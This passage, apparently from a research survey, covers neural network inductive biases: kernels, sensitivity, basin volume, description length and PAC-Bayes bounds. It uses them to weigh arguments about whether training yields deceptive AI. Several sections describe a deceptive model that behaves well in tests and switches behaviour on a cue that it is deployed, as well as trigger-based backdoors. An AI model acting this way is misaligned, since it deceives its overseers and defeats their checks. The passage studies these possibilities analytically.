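A fixed kernel may describe later training better than early training. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracked the tangent kernel of an image transformer over 800 passes through its data. The kernel changed sharply in the first 50 passes and hardly at all after about 200. The measurement covered only ten training examples, but it suggests that the network first learns a kernel from its data and then behaves much as if that kernel were fixed.

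Fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model, starts from such a learned kernel. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters and penalised it for moving away from its pretrained weights. They compared its outputs with those of a linear approximation, which behaves like a tangent kernel fixed at the pretrained weights. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 reduced the gap between the two from 1.47 to 1.12 on a task of judging grammar, where accuracy stayed near 80%, and from 2.79 to 2.30 on a sentiment task, where accuracy fell from 91.6% to 91.2%.

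So the approximation is imperfect even when the penalty keeps the weights close to their starting point, and Rahimi Afzal and colleagues acknowledge that it failed in some earlier experiments. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel does stay stable for wide enough pretrained transformers.

A pretrained model also has a bias when it learns from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, gave models with 8 to 32 billion parameters up to 49 input-output pairs from a random function and asked for the next output. They calculated which Gaussian process made the models' answers most probable. The best fit was the process with the roughest functions when the function had one variable, but the one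 with the smoothest when it had three or four.

The result for one variable is weak evidence of a bias towards roughness. A rough process spreads its predictions widely, so it gives a fairly high probability to almost any answer. When Akata and colleagues applied the same scoring to predictions from a smooth Gaussian process, the rough process again scored highest. Fine-tuning the models on smooth functions also shifted their bias towards such functions, so pretraining does not fix the bias permanently.

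### Low sensitivity in transformers

For functions of bits, the counterpart of smoothness is low sensitivity. The sensitivity of a function at an input is the number of bits that would change the output if flipped individually, and its average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs. For inputs of N bits, parity (whether the number of ones is even or odd) has an average sensitivity of N, because every flip changes the answer, while the function that copies the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1.

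*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for long enough strings, almost every transformer with random weights has many inputs of sensitivity zero, where flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. Parity has no such inputs, so random weights almost never compute it on very long strings. The same is true of copying the first bit, although that function has low average sensitivity.

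In the experiments, the bias towards low sensitivity persisted after training. The transformers failed to learn parity but learned to report whether most bits were ones. They also learned to copy the first bit of moderately long inputs, which shows how long the inputs must be before the theorem applies.

### Does a smooth bias rule out a sudden change?

Belrose and Pope reason that networks prefer functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little. A deceptive model, by contrast, has to behave well until a subtle cue indicates that it is no longer in a test and could escape, and then change its behaviour drastically.

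We can quantify this with a Gaussian process. Let an output of 1 mean good behaviour and −1 mean bad behaviour, and suppose training has fixed the output at 1 for some input without the cue. If the kernel value between this input and the same input with the cue is 0.98, the prediction for the second has mean 0.98 and standard deviation 0.2. An output of −1 is then ten standard deviations below the mean, and the probability of an output of −1 or below is about 10^−23. That probability rises to 4% if the kernel value is 0.5, and to 13% if it is 0.1. The argument is therefore strong only if the two inputs are nearly identical under the kernel.

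Two texts with nearly the same words can be far apart in a network's learned features. Adding "not" to a film review can reverse its meaning, and changing one digit changes the answer to a sum, so a competent language model has to respond sharply to small changes in its input. If the model has a feature s that equals −1 in a test and 1 in real use, a policy that outputs −s is linear in that feature, even though a single sentence in the prompt could switch it from good behaviour to bad.

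Some theory supports the idea that the bias towards smoothness applies to learned structure. Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, study language models whose internal representations take on the structure of the process that generated the prompt, even where that structure departs from the meanings learned in pretraining. They prove that these representations are biased towards smoothness.

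A fixed random kernel has no feature like s unless the inputs already make the difference obvious. A pretrained model's kernel may have one, learned from text about AI testing. Researchers could check this by computing the tangent kernel between matched prompts with and without a cue. A low value would greatly weaken Belrose and Pope's argument for that model and cue.

In the discussion of their essay, Steven Byrnes made the related argument that a prior may well count against the planning ability that deception needs, but anyone asking about very capable models has already assumed that training overcame that bias. The same assumption arguably covers the ability to tell a test from real use, though a model with that ability won't necessarily use it to deceive.

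Low average sensitivity gives Belrose and Pope less help than it seems to. Suppose a model changes its answer only when k particular bits all have the right values. If those bits all match, flipping any of the k switches the trigger off. If all but one match, only flipping that one switches it on. Adding up these cases gives an average sensitivity of

k · 2^(1−k).

For k = 20, this is about 0.00004, far below the value of 1 for copying the first bit, which transformers can learn. A more specific cue adds even less. Only about 0.002% of inputs have any sensitivity to the 20-bit trigger, so the theorem of Kövér and colleagues doesn't exclude the trigger either. A sharp change on one input in a million barely raises average sensitivity, but the Gaussian process penalises it in full, however rare the input.

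Nor can spectral bias prevent deception by making a sudden switch slow to learn. If the cue never appears in training, training never has to teach the switch. The kernel then matters only through how far good behaviour carries over to inputs with the cue. In the tangent-kernel limit, the trained output at a new input x is

f_final(x) = f_initial(x) + a correction that depends on the similarity of x to the training inputs.

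If the cue barely changes the kernel values, the correction applies almost in full and the good behaviour carries over, as Belrose and Pope expect. If the cue makes the input very different from everything in training, the correction is close to zero and the model behaves as it did before fine-tuning, which could be good or bad.

A deceptive model could also wait for something less subtle than a small cue, namely evidence that trainers would find hard to fake, such as a long record of real events or access to systems that no test had offered. Such inputs could differ from the training data in many ways, and a preference for smooth functions would then do little to extend good behaviour to them.

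## Basin volume: counting weight settings around a trained network

Kernels describe networks so wide that each weight barely moves in training. For a network of ordinary size, researchers can measure how far the trained weights can change before the network behaves differently. The basin volume is the amount of weight space around a trained network in which behaviour stays nearly the same. Random weights are more likely to land in a large basin than in a small one. According to the volume hypothesis, this largely explains which solutions training finds.

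### From volume to bits

Measuring volume requires a prior over weights, such as the distribution from which developers draw a network's starting weights. If a region holds a fraction 2^−b of the prior's probability, it takes about b bits to specify a network in that region. Suppose a sender and a receiver share a long numbered list of weight settings drawn at random from the prior. About one setting in 2^b falls in the region, so the sender can expect to find one among the first 2^b or so entries, and needs about b bits to write down its number. The receiver gets a network that behaves in nearly the same way as the trained one, though not its exact weights.

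Suppose a network has ten weights, each equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and one solution works only if every weight lies in a particular 1/1,024 of its range. Each weight takes 10 bits to specify, so the solution takes 100. Another solution needs that precision for only seven weights. Of the other three, one can take any value (0 bits), one can lie anywhere in half of its range (1 bit) and one must lie in a particular sixteenth (4 bits). This solution takes 75 bits, so it has 2^25, or about 34 million, times the volume. In general, if k of the weights need only b₁, …, b_k bits instead of 10, the solution gains

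(10 − b₁) + … + (10 − b_k) bits.

Real basins have more complicated shapes, because a change in one weight can compensate for a change in another. But small differences in how far each weight can vary still add up to large differences in volume. If each of a million weights can vary over a range 1% wider, the volume grows by a factor of 1.01^1,000,000, or about 14,000 bits. That is far more than the roughly 50 bits that a simpler goal could save in Carlsmith's estimate.

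Basin volume also differs from P(f), which adds up all the weight settings that compute f, wherever they are in weight space.

### The rescaling objection

Many researchers have suspected that flat solutions, whose loss hardly rises when the weights change a little, generalise well. An old objection is that rescaling the weights can change a network's flatness and weight norm without changing its function. Suppose we double a ReLU neuron's 100 incoming weights and halve its one outgoing weight. Each incoming weight can now vary twice as much for the same effect on the output, and the outgoing weight half as much. The basin's ordinary volume therefore grows by a factor of 2^100/2 = 2^99, which makes the same function 99 bits simpler by this measure.

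Fixing a prior over the weights removes much of the problem. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, both weights come from a standard Gaussian distribution, and we accept any network in which ab is between 0.99 and 1.01. The weights (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) both qualify, but the prior makes a value near 100 almost impossible. The region of accepted weights, which includes every rescaled version of (1, 1), has a probability of about 0.27%, or 8.5 bits. Without a prior, we would have to measure the region by its area, which is infinite. Rescaling moves the network from one point in the region to another, so it can't change the region's probability.

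The total depends on the prior, much as program length depends on the programming language, but the distribution of starting weights is a natural choice of prior. A method that examines only the area around one trained network measures only part of the region, so its result may still change under rescaling.

### Networks found by guessing

Volume matters for trained networks only if training tends to end in large regions. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, separate the effect of volume from that of the optimiser. For two regions A and B with low training loss,

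P(A)/P(B) = [V(A)/V(B)] · [D(A)/D(B)].

P is the probability that training ends in a region, and V is the region's prior probability. D measures how much more often training ends at a typical point in the region than random sampling would. This suggests a version of the volume hypothesis in which the ratio of two regions' volumes matters more than the ratio of their densities. If we find networks by guessing weights at random, D(A)/D(B) is 1 for any regions A and B, so any difference between guessing and SGD must come from the optimiser.

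Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, drew every weight of a small image network at random between −1 and 1, and repeated this until the network classified all its training images correctly. The network had over 10,000 weights and learned to distinguish two classes of image from between 2 and 32 examples. Although it could have fitted those examples while misclassifying 10,000 test images, the networks found by guessing were about as accurate on new images as those trained with SGD. The comparison used networks with similar training loss after normalising their weights, and Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that SGD would otherwise do much better.

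Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the starting weights had put SGD at a disadvantage. They produced 2,000 networks with SGD and 2,000 by guessing, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guessing averaged 82.8%. With a standard choice of smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Large weights make a network's outputs large, so the loss is close to zero as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly, and SGD almost stops learning. Guessing gave the same results with either choice, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network doesn't change which class it picks. Making the networks wider improved SGD's accuracy but hardly affected guessing, and making them deeper hurt both.

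These experiments used very little data because guessing soon becomes impractical. Matching 32 two-way labels by luck takes about four billion tries. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reached 600 training images in ten classes by restricting every weight to 1 or −1, so that volume became a count of networks. It explored these networks with a random walk that becomes less likely to return to combinations of training and test accuracy it has often visited. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally, the number of networks with each combination can be calculated from the adjustments to its probabilities. Across three architectures and two image datasets, SGD's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew from 30 to 600 images.

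Pakman and colleagues suggest that this reconciles Peleg and Hein's result with work by Yang and others (2026), who used larger training sets. In many of the models Yang and others studied, the most common test accuracy among low-loss networks was similar to or better than SGD's. The role of width is less clear. For matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network, *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that networks found by guessing generalise worse as they get wider but better as they get deeper.

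More data might not bring SGD closer to random sampling in whether it finds an aligned or a deceptive model, because the extra examples would not distinguish the two. The small experiments in which the optimiser mattered a lot may be the better guide to that question.

### Why random networks can match narrow ones

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, prove that guessing the weights of a wide network (the student) generalises well if a narrower network (the teacher) could have produced the training labels. In the main version of the proof, each weight takes one of Q possible values, including zero. A student computes the same function as the teacher if some of its neurons copy the teacher's and the remaining neurons have outgoing weights of zero. The incoming weights of these remaining neurons then have no effect, so they can take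 any value.

For example, suppose the networks have 100 inputs and one hidden layer, with 10 hidden neurons in the teacher and 1,000 in the student. Each weight has 16 possible values, or 4 bits, so the student's 101,000 weights hold 404,000 bits. Copying the teacher fixes the 1,000 weights into the ten copied neurons and all 1,000 outgoing weights, which takes 8,000 bits. The other 99,000 weights are free, so at least a fraction 2^−8,000 of all possible students match the teacher.

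Let p be the probability that a random student matches the teacher. The theorem guarantees that a random student that fits N training examples has an error of at most ε on new ones, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

N > [ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε.

Guessing would reach a copy of the teacher after about 1/p tries, so it is in effect a choice among about 1/p candidates. The number of training examples needed to eliminate the bad candidates grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. In the example, about 111,000 are enough to guarantee an error below 5% with 95% probability. A bound that counted all the student's weights would require 5.6 million.

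Nobody knows whether real tasks have teachers this narrow. Buzaglo and colleagues calculate that their bound could account for one standard network's 25% error on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, if a teacher existed that was a twentieth as wide as that network and had about 159,000 weights. They can't check whether such a teacher exists, because very narrow networks are hard to train.

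*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) extends the proof to deep networks whose weights can take any value in a fixed range. An exact copy of the teacher then has probability zero, so the proof counts students whose weights are close to those of a copy. This works only if small changes to the teacher's weights preserve its behaviour, so the teacher needs a basin of its own. The paper also allows some training labels to be wrong. A random student that fits the wrong labels still mostly agrees with the true function elsewhere, as long as the wrong labels are few enough for the size of the training set and the network.

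Like most tests of a prior, both theorems cover only inputs from the same source as the training data, so the teacher could be a narrow deceptive network just as well as a narrow aligned one.

### Estimating the volume of a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose estimated volumes around networks trained with SGD. They moved from the trained weights in random directions and recorded the distance r at which the network's predictions differed from the original ones by more than a small threshold. In n dimensions, volume is proportional to the average of r^n over all directions. When n is in the millions, the longest distance in the sample dominates this average. A sample will usually miss the rare directions in which the weights could move furthest, so the method tends to underestimate volume by an enormous factor. The chance of overestimating it by a factor of 10^m is at most 10^−m. Sampling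 flatter directions more often, using information the optimiser had already collected, raised the estimates considerably.

For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimated a probability of one in 10^360,000,000 that random starting weights would fall in the region around the trained network. That is about 1.2 billion bits, or nearly 39 bits per weight, which is more than the 32 bits computers commonly use to store a weight. Some of the excess probably comes from underestimating the region's volume. Training may also have made some weights much larger than is likely under the prior.

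Scherlis and Belrose then compared two image networks with 3.4 million weights each, one trained normally and one "poisoned" by also rewarding wrong answers on a separate set of images. Both fitted the ordinary training images, but the poisoned network generalised worse and had a smaller estimated volume. The difference in volume appeared even when they tested behaviour only on clean training images, on which the two networks performed alike. The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training, until around 30,000 steps, when its errors on new images began to diverge from those on the poison set.

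Networks in larger basins do not always generalise better. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, confirmed that poisoned networks have smaller basins on two standard image datasets. But they also trained networks on different amounts of correctly labelled data and compared their basins using only the loss on a small dataset. Networks trained on just that small dataset had the largest basins and generalised very badly, while those trained on more data had smaller basins and generalised much better. Volume therefore helped predict which solution SGD would find, but a larger volume did not mean better generalisation. In two simpler tasks, SGD found solutions with smaller basins than the alternatives. Fan and colleagues suggest that there may have been many such solutions, with a large combined volume.

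At a degenerate solution, some changes to the weights have no effect. Singular learning theory refines the idea of volume near such solutions by measuring how quickly the volume shrinks as the allowed increase in loss approaches zero.

### Many possible goals or more fixed weights

Volume could favour deceptive models because many different goals could lead a model to deceive. In the counting argument that *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* attacks, Carlsmith points out that an aligned model needs a fairly specific goal, while a deceptive model could have any of a very wide range of long-term goals. The weights that store a deceptive model's goal can therefore vary to some extent without changing its good behaviour in training. Each goal might occupy only a small region of weight space, but the regions could add up to a large volume.

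Volume could also count against deceptive models, because any extra stored machinery for deception would fix weights that are otherwise free. Suppose there are G possible deceptive goals, each with its own region, and each region takes m more bits to specify than the aligned model's region. Then

V(deceptive) / V(aligned) ≈ G · 2^−m.

If all 2^50 concepts in Carlsmith's illustration could serve as deceptive goals, the deceptive models would have the larger total volume only for m below 50. In the example with 100 inputs, adding one neuron to the teacher fixes another 100 weights, or 400 bits, so a little extra machinery could outweigh a huge number of goals. But if any capable model already has the knowledge and planning ability that deception needs, as Hubinger expects, m could be close to zero.

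Nobody has measured G or m. Scherlis and Belrose hope that volume estimates will eventually help detect scheming and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off), but they did not test this. No later study appears to have measured the volume of networks with hidden conditional behaviour. Poisoned networks are the closest substitute, but they have to give wrong answers to many ordinary images. This may require a lot of memorisation, while a deceptive model could follow one compact rule about when to change its behaviour.

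Researchers could train pairs of networks that behave identically except when a trigger is present, and compare their volumes. They would have to include inputs with the trigger when testing whether behaviour had changed, because a region defined using only ordinary inputs could contain both kinds of network. But measuring the basin around one deceptive network would help to estimate m, not G, which depends on how many other such regions exist. The estimates would also have to become far more precise. A gap of 50 bits is a factor of about 10^15, while single samples in Scherlis and Belrose's method differ by thousands or even millions of orders of magnitude.

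## Minimum description length: how many bits a trained network takes

Basin volume gives how many bits it takes to specify a network that behaves nearly like the trained one. The minimum description length principle adds to this the bits needed to describe the training data using the model, and selects the model with the smallest total. That model may not fit some training examples, if fitting them would add more bits to the model's description than it would save on the data's.

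### The two-part code

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have a set of images, but only the sender has the labels. The sender can transmit a model, then whatever else the receiver needs to recover the labels. The total length of this two-part code is

L(model) + Σ log₂(1/p(y_i | x_i)),

where p(y_i | x_i) is the probability the model gives to the correct label for image x_i. A label takes no bits if the model was certain of it and 3 bits if the model gave it a probability of 1/8. The sum is the loss that developers ordinarily minimise in training, measured in bits.

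Unlike K(f), the model term is computable, because researchers choose a code whose lengths they can calculate, such as 32 bits per weight. An L-bit description corresponds to a prior probability of 2^−L, so choosing a code means choosing a prior.

The data term determines how much complexity is worthwhile. A model that is 1,000 bits longer than another gives a shorter total description only if it saves more than 1,000 bits on the labels. The best model can therefore change as the dataset grows.

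### Three ways to count the bits

Suppose there are 100 labels, 80 ones and 20 zeros, and a model has a single weight, the probability it gives to a one. Without the model, the labels take 100 bits to encode. With the weight at 0.8, they take 72.2 bits, plus the bits needed to encode the weight.

The sender can quantise the weight by rounding it to one of a few allowed values. With eight evenly spaced values, the closest is 0.8125. It takes 3 bits to specify and raises the data term only to 72.3, for a total of 75.3 bits. At the usual 32 bits, the total would be 104.2, which is worse than having no model.

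Another method uses noisy weights. The sender and receiver agree on a prior α over weights, and the sender conveys a random draw from a narrower distribution β. A technique called bits-back coding makes the expected length

KL(β‖α) + the average data term under β,

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(β‖α) measures how far β departs from α. With a uniform prior and a weight anywhere between 0.73 and 0.87, the divergence is log₂(1/0.14) ≈ 2.8 bits. The average data term is 73.0, so the total is 75.8.

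The prequential code encodes the labels one at a time, using the model's prediction for each, and never sends the weight. Before decoding each label, the receiver trains the model on the labels received so far. If the model predicts a 1 with probability (ones so far + 1)/(labels so far + 2), the total is 75.5 bits, whatever order the labels come in.

The three totals are close because, under strong assumptions, codes like these all approach the same length. According to a result cited in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018), that length is the number of bits the data unavoidably take plus (d/2) log₂ n, for d weights and n examples. Here that is 72.2 + 3.3 = 75.5 bits. But neural networks usually violate the assumptions, and the code lengths then differ widely. The table's last column gives Blier and Ollivier's figures for the labels of 60,000 handwritten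 digits.

| Code | 100 labels, one weight | 60,000 digit labels |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 100 bits | 199,000 bits |
| 32 bits per weight | 104 | over 8.6 million |
| Compressed weights | 75 | over 400,000 |
| Noisy weights | 76 | 22,200 |
| One item at a time | 76 | 4,100 |

The digit figures come from different networks. Those for stored weights leave out the data term, so their real totals are even higher. Training with noisy weights explicitly minimises the length of the code, so Blier and Ollivier were surprised that it did so much worse than prequential coding, and they could not explain why.

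### How far the codes disagree about one network

The codes still give different lengths when they describe the same network. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with 100 million weights on two billion tokens. Such a network takes 3.2 billion bits at 32 bits per weight, or 400 million at 4 bits if rounding the weights does no harm. The prequential code took more than 3.2 billion bits because it has to record the exact training data, including everything unpredictable in it.

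Researchers often estimate the model's share of a prequential code by subtracting the data's code length under the final model from the total. This gives the area between the loss curve and the final loss (3.3 bits in the small example), but the network can't be rebuilt from it. It can be rebuilt from a requential code, the method Qiu and colleagues introduced. A student network generates candidate training samples, and a teacher network trained on real data determines which one the student trains on. The receiver can generate the same candidates, so the code only has to record which one was chosen, which takes few bits when the two networks' predictions are similar.

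For the 100-million-weight transformers, this code took fewer than the 400 million bits of the 4-bit code. Larger networks took fewer bits than smaller ones to reach a given loss, despite having up to a hundred times as many weights. These figures are only upper limits, because the code includes information that the student learned and later forgot. The code describes the student, which only approximates the teacher.

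*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) connects these measurements to basins through a code based on weight volume, in which the model term is the number of bits needed to specify a basin. With n examples, the model's probabilities are worth specifying to within an error of about 1/n. The volume of weights within the allowed error shrinks roughly as that error to the power λ, so the model term grows as λ log₂ n. The proof assumes independent examples and a model class that contains the true source. A low λ means that many changes to the weights have little effect. Among language models with up to 6.9 billion weights, those with a higher estimated λ tolerated less quantisation before their loss rose, which supports λ as a measure of how much information the weights hold.

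### When more data replaces a shortcut

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use the two-part code to predict which feature a network will rely on. For N training examples, they score each candidate model by

L(model) + N · (excess loss per example),

where the excess is measured against the true probabilities. With few examples, the model term dominates, so a simple shortcut wins. With many, the more accurate model wins, however complex it is. The switch comes at

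N = (extra bits in the complex model) / (bits it saves per example).

For example, suppose colour indicates the right label 75% of the time and shape always does. Encoding the labels using colour then takes about 0.81 more bits per label than using shape. If the shape rule itself takes 5,000 more bits to describe than the colour rule, it gives the shorter total description after about 6,200 examples.

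In the experiments, networks had to sort coloured images of handwritten digits into those below 5 and those 5 or above. In one setting, colour was a simple but unreliable cue, while shape was a complex but perfect one. The networks relied on colour when they had little data and on shape when they had more.

More data could also make a network less robust. In another setting, Marty and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels, so shape gave the right answer only 85% of the time. The link between colour and label was reversed in half the images, and a watermark at the edge of each image showed which half it came from. A network that memorised 100 watermark patterns could use them with colour to get every label right. The networks relied on shape at intermediate dataset sizes but on the watermarks at large ones, so they would fail if the watermarks changed. When there were more watermark patterns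 to memorise, the networks needed more data before they switched, as the theory predicts.

Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The networks shifted gradually, but the theory predicts a sudden switch because it considers only models that use one kind of feature at a time. The test is also partly circular. Marty and colleagues estimated each model term with a prequential code, by training networks on data in which only one feature was informative and adding up their excess loss. A "simple" feature is therefore one that such networks learn from few examples. The experiments show that how quickly networks learn each feature separately predicts which one they use when several are available, but they don't show that networks favor short programs.

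The theory also fits the earlier experiment by Scimeca and colleagues, in which colour and shape both predicted every label. Neither rule had any excess loss, so no amount of such data could have moved the networks from colour to shape.

### Codes that approach the shortest program

Most codes for networks miss some kinds of regularity. A code that spends a fixed number of bits on every weight gives a network the same length whether its weights follow a pattern or not. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, prove that codes for transformers exist without this weakness. As the networks get more layers and longer inputs, the smallest total comes within a constant of

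min over f of [K(f) + the data term under f],

whatever the dataset. They call such codes asymptotically optimal.

The proof uses a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights. The compiler stores the program in learned tokens in front of the input and sets the remaining weights to act as an interpreter. Under the prior, this network's description is as long as the program. Shaw and colleagues also construct a version that gradient descent can optimize. It uses noisy weights and a prior with several peaks whose positions are adjusted in training. A network gets a short description if its weights cluster around a few values. All layers share the same weights, so running for longer does not lengthen the description.

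They tested this version on parity (whether a string has an even or odd number of ones). The "longer strings" column gives accuracy on strings longer than those in training.

| Network | Model term | Training accuracy | Longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Trained on the new objective | 2.8 million bits | 100% | 60.4% |
| Built by hand with the compiler | 870 bits | 100% | 100% |

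The objective strongly favours the hand-built network, which is also the one that generalises, but training from random weights did not come close to it. In a smaller network with the same problem, Shaw and colleagues found that the prior collapsed to a single peak during training, which removed the reward for clustering. Musat's theorem about weight decay has the same limitation, because it describes only the best possible network.

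The constant in this guarantee, like the one in the invariance theorem, could exceed the difference of a few dozen bits between a deceptive and an aligned model.

### Description length under limited computation

A learner with limited time may be unable to use the shortest description. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, therefore minimise the two-part code only over programs P that run within a time limit T:

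P* = the program that minimises |P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))].

Here |P| is the program's length, X is the data, and E is the average over the data's source. The epiplexity of the data, |P*|, measures the structure that a learner with this time limit can extract. The remaining term, the time-bounded entropy, measures what still looks random to that learner.

A pseudorandom generator shows the difference from K. It stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from coin flips. The generator and seed together form a short program for the string, so K is small. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a learner limited to polynomial time, an n-bit string from the generator has an entropy of almost n and an epiplexity close to a constant. The learner can't find the seed, so it has no structure to store except that the bits look random.

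Limited computation can also make the best description longer. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the result of running simple rules on a row of cells for 48 steps. One rule produced repetitive patterns that the models learned almost at once, and another produced patterns they never learned to predict. A third rule had an equally short program, but the models kept getting better at predicting its results and absorbed far more structure. A learner with unlimited time could run the rule, but one with less time has to learn many partial regularities instead.

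A time limit weakens the simplicity argument for deception, much as a steep speed penalty does, because a model that can't infer the training objective in time has to store some of it. An aligned model may also lack the time to infer what its pointer refers to, so the effect on the comparison between the two is uncertain. The estimates are also much too coarse to settle the comparison. Finzi and colleagues measured epiplexity with both prequential and requential methods, and the prequential figure was typically several times the requential one.

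### Deceptive and aligned models under the two-part code

For a deceptive model D and an aligned model A, the difference in total length after N examples is

[L(D) − L(A)] + N · [loss(D) − loss(A)].

If both models make the same predictions throughout training, the second bracket is zero and the ranking depends only on the model term. More data of the same kind then never change the ranking, as in the zero-error posterior. By contrast, each example that a shortcut like colour predicts badly adds to its total description length.

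The two models' predictions would have to match very closely, though. Carlsmith estimated that a simpler goal saves at most about 50 bits. A loss difference of one twenty-billionth of a bit per token adds up to the same amount over a trillion training tokens. If deceptive reasoning made predictions worse by more than that, the aligned model would have the shorter literal two-part code. The deceptive model would have the shorter code if it predicted slightly better, perhaps because it had a stronger motive to do well. SGD probably can't respond to differences this small, since the random choice of batches has a much larger effect.

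With a code based on weight volume, more data can change the size of the gap between the two models. *You Are What You Eat* gives the total description length for a solution as roughly n · loss + λ log n, up to smaller terms. At equal loss, the gap is (λ_D − λ_A) log n. More data requires more precise weights, which adds more bits to the solution with the higher λ. If the two values of λ differ by 5, the gap is about 100 bits after a million examples and 150 after a billion. Once n is large enough for this term to dominate, more data doesn't change which solution has the shorter description.

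The codes that are shortest in practice cannot distinguish an aligned model from a deceptive one. A prequential code depends only on the predictions made during training, so two runs with the same loss curve get the same code length, even if only one produces a deceptive model. To tell the receiver which model to rebuild, the sender would have to specify the random seed. If one seed in a thousand led to a deceptive model, specifying such a seed would take about 10 bits, and the deceptive model would count as more complex only because it was rarer. Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, calls this "trivial simplicity", where "simple" just means "probable beforehand". Such a code can't be used to predict how often training produces deceptive models, because calculating the code lengths requires knowing that frequency.

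## PAC-Bayes compression bounds and whether they vindicate Occam's razor

PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct") bounds connect a model's description length to its performance on new data. They guarantee that a model's error on new data from the same source is close to its training error when the model has a short description under a prior fixed in advance. Researchers have computed nonvacuous bounds, meaning ones that beat guessing, for image classifiers and for language models with up to 70 billion weights. A tight bound doesn't show that training tends to find simple solutions, though some of these researchers see their results as support for Occam's razor.

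### From one model to every model

Let R(h) be the error rate of a model h on new examples, and R̂(h) its error rate on n independent training examples from the same source. If we choose h before seeing the data, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the training error is misleadingly low:

Pr[R(h) ≥ R̂(h) + t] ≤ e^(−2nt²).

Training chooses h after seeing the data, so it may pick a model that fits them partly by luck. The proof in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* deals with this by making the guarantee hold for all candidate models at once. Before seeing the data, we choose a prior P over a countable list of models and a total failure probability δ, such as 0.05. We then allow each model a failure probability of P(h)δ, which determines its margin t(h):

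e^(−2n·t(h)²) = P(h)δ, so t(h) = √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

By the union bound, the chance that at least one model fails is at most the sum of their separate chances, Σ P(h)δ, which is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model on the list therefore satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

including the one that training finds. The square root is the complexity penalty. If h takes L bits under the code that corresponds to P, then ln(1/P(h)) = L ln 2, or about 0.69L. For a loss that ranges over an interval of width Δ instead of from 0 to 1, we multiply the penalty by Δ.

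A PAC-Bayes bound covers a distribution Q over models, which may depend on the training data. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, give a version by David McAllester:

E_Q[R(h)] ≤ E_Q[R̂(h)] + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1)].

E_Q is the average over models drawn from Q, and KL(Q‖P) is the same divergence that measured the description length of noisy weights, now in natural logarithms. If Q contains only a single model h, the divergence equals ln(1/P(h)) and the bound is almost the same as the first one. If Q covers a large basin of equally good networks, the divergence is smaller than it would be for any one of them.

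### When a bound is vacuous

Suppose a network with a million weights learns to sort 50,000 images into ten equally common classes. Guessing gives an error of 90%, so any bound at or above 90% is vacuous. With δ = 0.05, the first bound gives:

| What the description contains | Bits | Penalty | Training error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every weight at 32 bits | 32,000,000 | 1,489% | 0% | 1,489% |
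| Every weight at 4 bits | 4,000,000 | 527% | 0% | 527% |
| A list of 50,000 random labels | 166,000 | 107% | 0% | 107% |
| A heavily compressed network | 10,000 | 26% | 5% | 31% |

Only the last bound is nonvacuous. Even with no training errors, the description has to be shorter than about 117,000 bits, or 2.3 bits per image, for the bound to beat guessing. A random label takes 3.3 bits to encode, so a network that has memorised random labels will almost certainly have a vacuous bound under any prior. Halving the penalty requires four times as much data or a description a quarter as long.

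### Bounds for image classifiers

Lotfi and colleagues credit Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy with the first nonvacuous bound for a deep network, in 2017. Dziugaite and Roy started from a solution found by SGD and spread Q over a large volume of low-loss weights around it. Their bound guaranteed an error of at most 16.1% for sorting handwritten digits into two groups. It applied to networks with weights drawn at random from Q, not to the SGD solution.

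*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) applied standard compression methods to trained networks. Its upper bound on the ImageNet error rate was 96.5%, compared with 99.9% for guessing among the 1,000 classes. The paper calls its bounds "far from tight" and estimates that compressing a network to about 30 kilobytes, a tenth of the size achieved, would give a tight bound.

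In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues built compression into training. They wrote the network's weights as

θ = θ₀ + Aw,

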